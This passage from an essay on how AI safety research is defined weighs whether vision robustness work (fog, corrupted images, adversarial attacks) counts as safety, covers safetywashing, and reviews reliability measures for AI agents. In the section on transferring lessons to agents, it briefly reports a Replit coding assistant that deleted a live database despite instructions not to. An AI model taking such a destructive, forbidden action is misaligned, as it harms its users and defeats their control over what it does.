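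Some of the vision research clearly qualifies as AI safety research. Roschewitz and colleagues wanted to stop a new scanner from causing missed cancers and false alarms, and NHTSA asks whether drivers get a warning before their cameras fail. Other cases are less clear because the definition depends on a project's aim. A team that raises the average score on ACDC by 0.8 points may hope to make cars safer or may mainly want to rank first, and its paper would probably mention safety either way.

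The definition is also broad. Developing a better car radar for fog could count as AI safety research even if the radar used no machine learning, as long as the aim was to prevent crashes caused by a driving system's vision. A defender of the Safety Conception could accept this, since the radar might prevent more deaths than a better neural network. But a funder who wants to know how much money goes to problems specific to AI would then need another term.

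Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want a broad field, but because they see AI safety as part of the tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say two trends conflict with their definition, and one is the growing habit of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Both pairs would count robustness research as AI safety, but they disagree about whether engineering should define the field.

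Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh based their case on 383 papers, selected from 2,783 found through databases and citations. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which includes damaged inputs. Risks from changing distributions formed the second-smallest of eight groups. The size of the noise group may be partly due to the search for words beginning with "robust", a term that statisticians have long used for methods that tolerate outliers. The review also left out papers on very particular applications without broader lessons for AI safety, so even this inclusive review could have excluded a study of one pneumonia detector at one new hospital.

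To classify a large collection of papers, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects in real-world conditions. Qualifying topics include distribution shift and corrupted input data. However, a paper is less likely to qualify if it presents better benchmark scores as the main evidence of its value, and work that only raises accuracy in general usually doesn't qualify.

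Many papers on adapting road-scene networks satisfy one of these rules but conflict with the other, because they study distribution shift but argue for their method with a benchmark score. A study like Lehmann and colleagues', which showed that satellite models stay confident under cloud, fits more easily because it gives users warning of a failure. ETO trained a classifier to imitate staff who had applied the definition by hand, and it advises readers to treat its figures as estimates.

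The table shows how each definition would treat two kinds of study. The entries for the broad definitions are inferred from their general rules.

| Source of the definition | Road-scene network tested in fog | Attack on an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Reliability | Reliability |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety | Safety |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Safety if the aim is to reduce harm | Safety if the aim is to reduce harm |
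| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Safety if the lesson applies beyond roads | Safety |
| ETO | Safety, less likely if the main evidence is a benchmark gain | Safety, with the same reservation |

As an example of research on adversarial robustness, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich that introduced ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich had complained about people confusing corruption robustness with adversarial robustness. Someone who relied on such citations to map the field would mostly miss the difference between robustness to fog and robustness to an attacker.

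### Safetywashing

Silva and Oduro keep reliability in its own class partly to stop "generic reliability gains from being counted as safety". They credit the idea to *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues. The term means presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise whenever models improve in general, a company can cite its newest model's score as evidence of safety work it never did. Dan Hendrycks, who introduced ImageNet-C and led the 2021 agenda, co-wrote the paper.

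ImageNet-C illustrates the worry. For the four networks whose scores appear in the first section, from AlexNet to ResNet-50, the correlation between error on clean images and mean corruption error (mCE) is 0.93. Four networks are too few for a firm estimate, but better classifiers clearly tended to do better on damaged images too. Robustness appeared to improve for years when measured by mCE, but there was almost no progress in relative mCE, which adjusts for clean error.

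The objection also fits the recent results on road scenes. Most of the improvement on ACDC since 2022 came from larger general-purpose models, and adaptation added less than a point. If those models would have appeared anyway, a funder who wants to reduce harm gains little by funding specialised adaptation methods.

That argument is about who deserves credit and what to fund next. It gives a carmaker no reason to reject the better backbone, which will miss fewer pedestrians whatever its developers intended. An engineer assessing one car would be right to count the improvement, while someone measuring the output of safety research could reasonably leave it out.

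Satellite models that were accurate and well calibrated on clean images still became overconfident on cloudy ones, and larger models lost about as much accuracy on shifted data as smaller ones. Better general performance had not solved these problems, so work on them is harder to dismiss as safetywashing. Research on whether a model's outputs indicate when it is failing seems to have a stronger claim to being safety research than research on average accuracy in bad weather, even when both use the same images.

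### From cars to AI agents

Another reason to keep narrow vision separate is that its lessons may not apply to the systems that frontier AI safety researchers study. An image classifier assigns a label from a fixed list, whereas an AI agent completes a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages. Methods for measuring reliability appear to transfer better than methods for improving it.

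*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives twelve measures for AI agents from the common principles by which aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control judge reliability. The measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and some are also used in medical imaging and remote sensing. The calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error, the formula that Lehmann and colleagues used. Another score is the AUC, computed on successes and failures instead of ill and healthy patients. It gives the probability that the agent was more confident on a task it completed than on one it failed.

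To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues disturb an agent's surroundings by making tools time out, reordering the fields in a database reply or rephrasing the user's request. These faults serve the same purpose as fog and blur in ImageNet-C. The score is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, while one that falls from 30% to 27% scores 0.90, although it fails far more often. Dividing by normal performance separates robustness from general ability, as relative mCE was meant to do.

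Consistency has no counterpart in most vision research, because a locked model gives the same image the same score every time. An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, estimate its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the others has the same 50% success rate as an agent with an even chance on every task. The first scores 1 for consistency, while the second scores close to 0 given enough runs. With five runs per task, the second agent's measured score would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and some splits will be lopsided by chance.

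Users could learn which tasks to give the first agent, much as an engineer can keep a car out of fog once tests show that it fails there. They could not do this with the second agent, even though both agents have the same average.

The safety measure multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks at the highest severity, 1.0, scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks at the lowest severity, 0.25. A company might tolerate the second agent and refuse the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but multiplying frequency by severity can hide them too, so a buyer would need to see both numbers.

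In a study of AI agents that covered 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy on two benchmarks. The areas that most need work, according to the study, are consistency and predictability. Poor predictability resembles the misleading confidence of the network tested on ACDC, but agents and segmentation networks may be overconfident for different reasons. The two benchmarks also cover few of the tasks that people give agents.

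Vision research contributed part of this toolkit. For calibration, Rabanser and colleagues cite 2017 work by Guo and colleagues, who tested mostly image classifiers and popularised temperature scaling. That correction barely helped satellite models on cloudy images, so anyone who corrects an agent's confidence on ordinary tasks should check the calibration again when the tools or instructions change.

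Safety engineering contributed more. The four principles came from standards for aircraft and reactors, and none came from domain adaptation. Safety cases also came from safety engineering, and since 2024 researchers, including some at the UK's AI Security Institute, have proposed them for frontier models. Hawkins argues that a detector misses few enough stop signs, and the developer of a frontier model might similarly argue that the model cannot help with a cyberattack. The developer's claim is harder to support, because a model may fail in testing only because the testers prompted it badly.

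The operational design domain is harder to transfer to general assistants. Hawkins could list the combinations of weather, light and damage in which a car might meet a road sign. A general assistant accepts any request a user can type, so its developer can't write such a list. The developer can still restrict what the assistant may do, for example by letting it read a database but not change it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Restricting its access rights would have prevented this without relying on the assistant to obey.

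An agent can be easier to confine than a car because ordinary software outside the agent can enforce its access rights, while a car has to recognise fog before it can avoid it. These limits help less when the agent needs broad access to do its job, which is also when an error can do the most damage.

General AI research has also influenced vision, mostly by improving capability. Apart from the general-purpose backbones, the clearest sign is that CVPR papers increasingly treat tasks such as detection as questions for a vision-language model. Lin found language models or vision-language models in 39.5% of CVPR abstracts in 2025. There is much less evidence that research on misalignment or deception has changed how anyone tests tumour detectors.

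### Survived, relabelled or never one field

Vision robustness research may have survived, continued under another name, or never belonged to the same field as the rest of AI safety. Each of these could be true of a different part of the research, so it helps to separate natural distribution shift from adversarial attacks.

The easiest claim to support is that both survived. Lin's combined category grew, and researchers published new work on shifts in road scenes, medical scans and satellite images throughout 2026. The evidence that the research kept its share of attention is weaker, since Khanbayov and Kurban found dilution and neither study isolates the three applications.

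Relabelling fits adversarial attacks on image classifiers best. Toner and Acharya mapped AI safety in 2022 by grouping papers by citations, and found three clusters on robustness with 6,154 papers in total. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all on attacks and defences, and they judged 96% of it relevant to AI safety. At that time, attacks on image models were close to the centre of what outsiders could identify as safety research. Silva and Oduro now file these attacks under reliability, and only 127 of their 2,182 safety papers were mainly about adversarial robustness.

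The meaning of "reliability" has also shifted. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of "AI reliability and security" research, focusing on language models. The list includes deception, control of AI systems and tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons, most of which Silva and Oduro would call safety. One study uses "reliability" for narrow vision models and the other for frontier risks, so a search for "AI reliability" can return two almost unrelated literatures.

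The survey's definition of importance can also leave out work on cars and hospitals without naming them. O'Brien and colleagues defined an important area as one where success would greatly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. NHTSA's case on poor visibility covers nine crashes and one death, so a specialist might rate work on detecting glare as unimportant by this standard, even if it would save lives every year. The rankings are only a rough guide, because only 53 of 515 invited researchers took part and some areas received only three ratings.

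Relabelling is a less convincing explanation for natural distribution shift, because the topic was never firmly inside AI safety. Statisticians had worked on covariate shift long before Amodei and colleagues listed it as a safety problem in 2016. Toner and Acharya's definition of robustness included accidental failures on unfamiliar data, but they left "distributional shift" out of their search because the term was too common, so we can't tell from their map whether papers on shift cited the rest of the safety literature.

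Co-authorship would be a better test. Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. They did not treat applied vision as a third group. If researchers working on scans and road scenes often wrote papers with alignment researchers before 2021 and then stopped, the field would have split. If they rarely did so even before 2021, the 2016 and 2021 agendas had adopted a problem from another field. A few people, such as Hendrycks, could connect the two literatures without making them one field.
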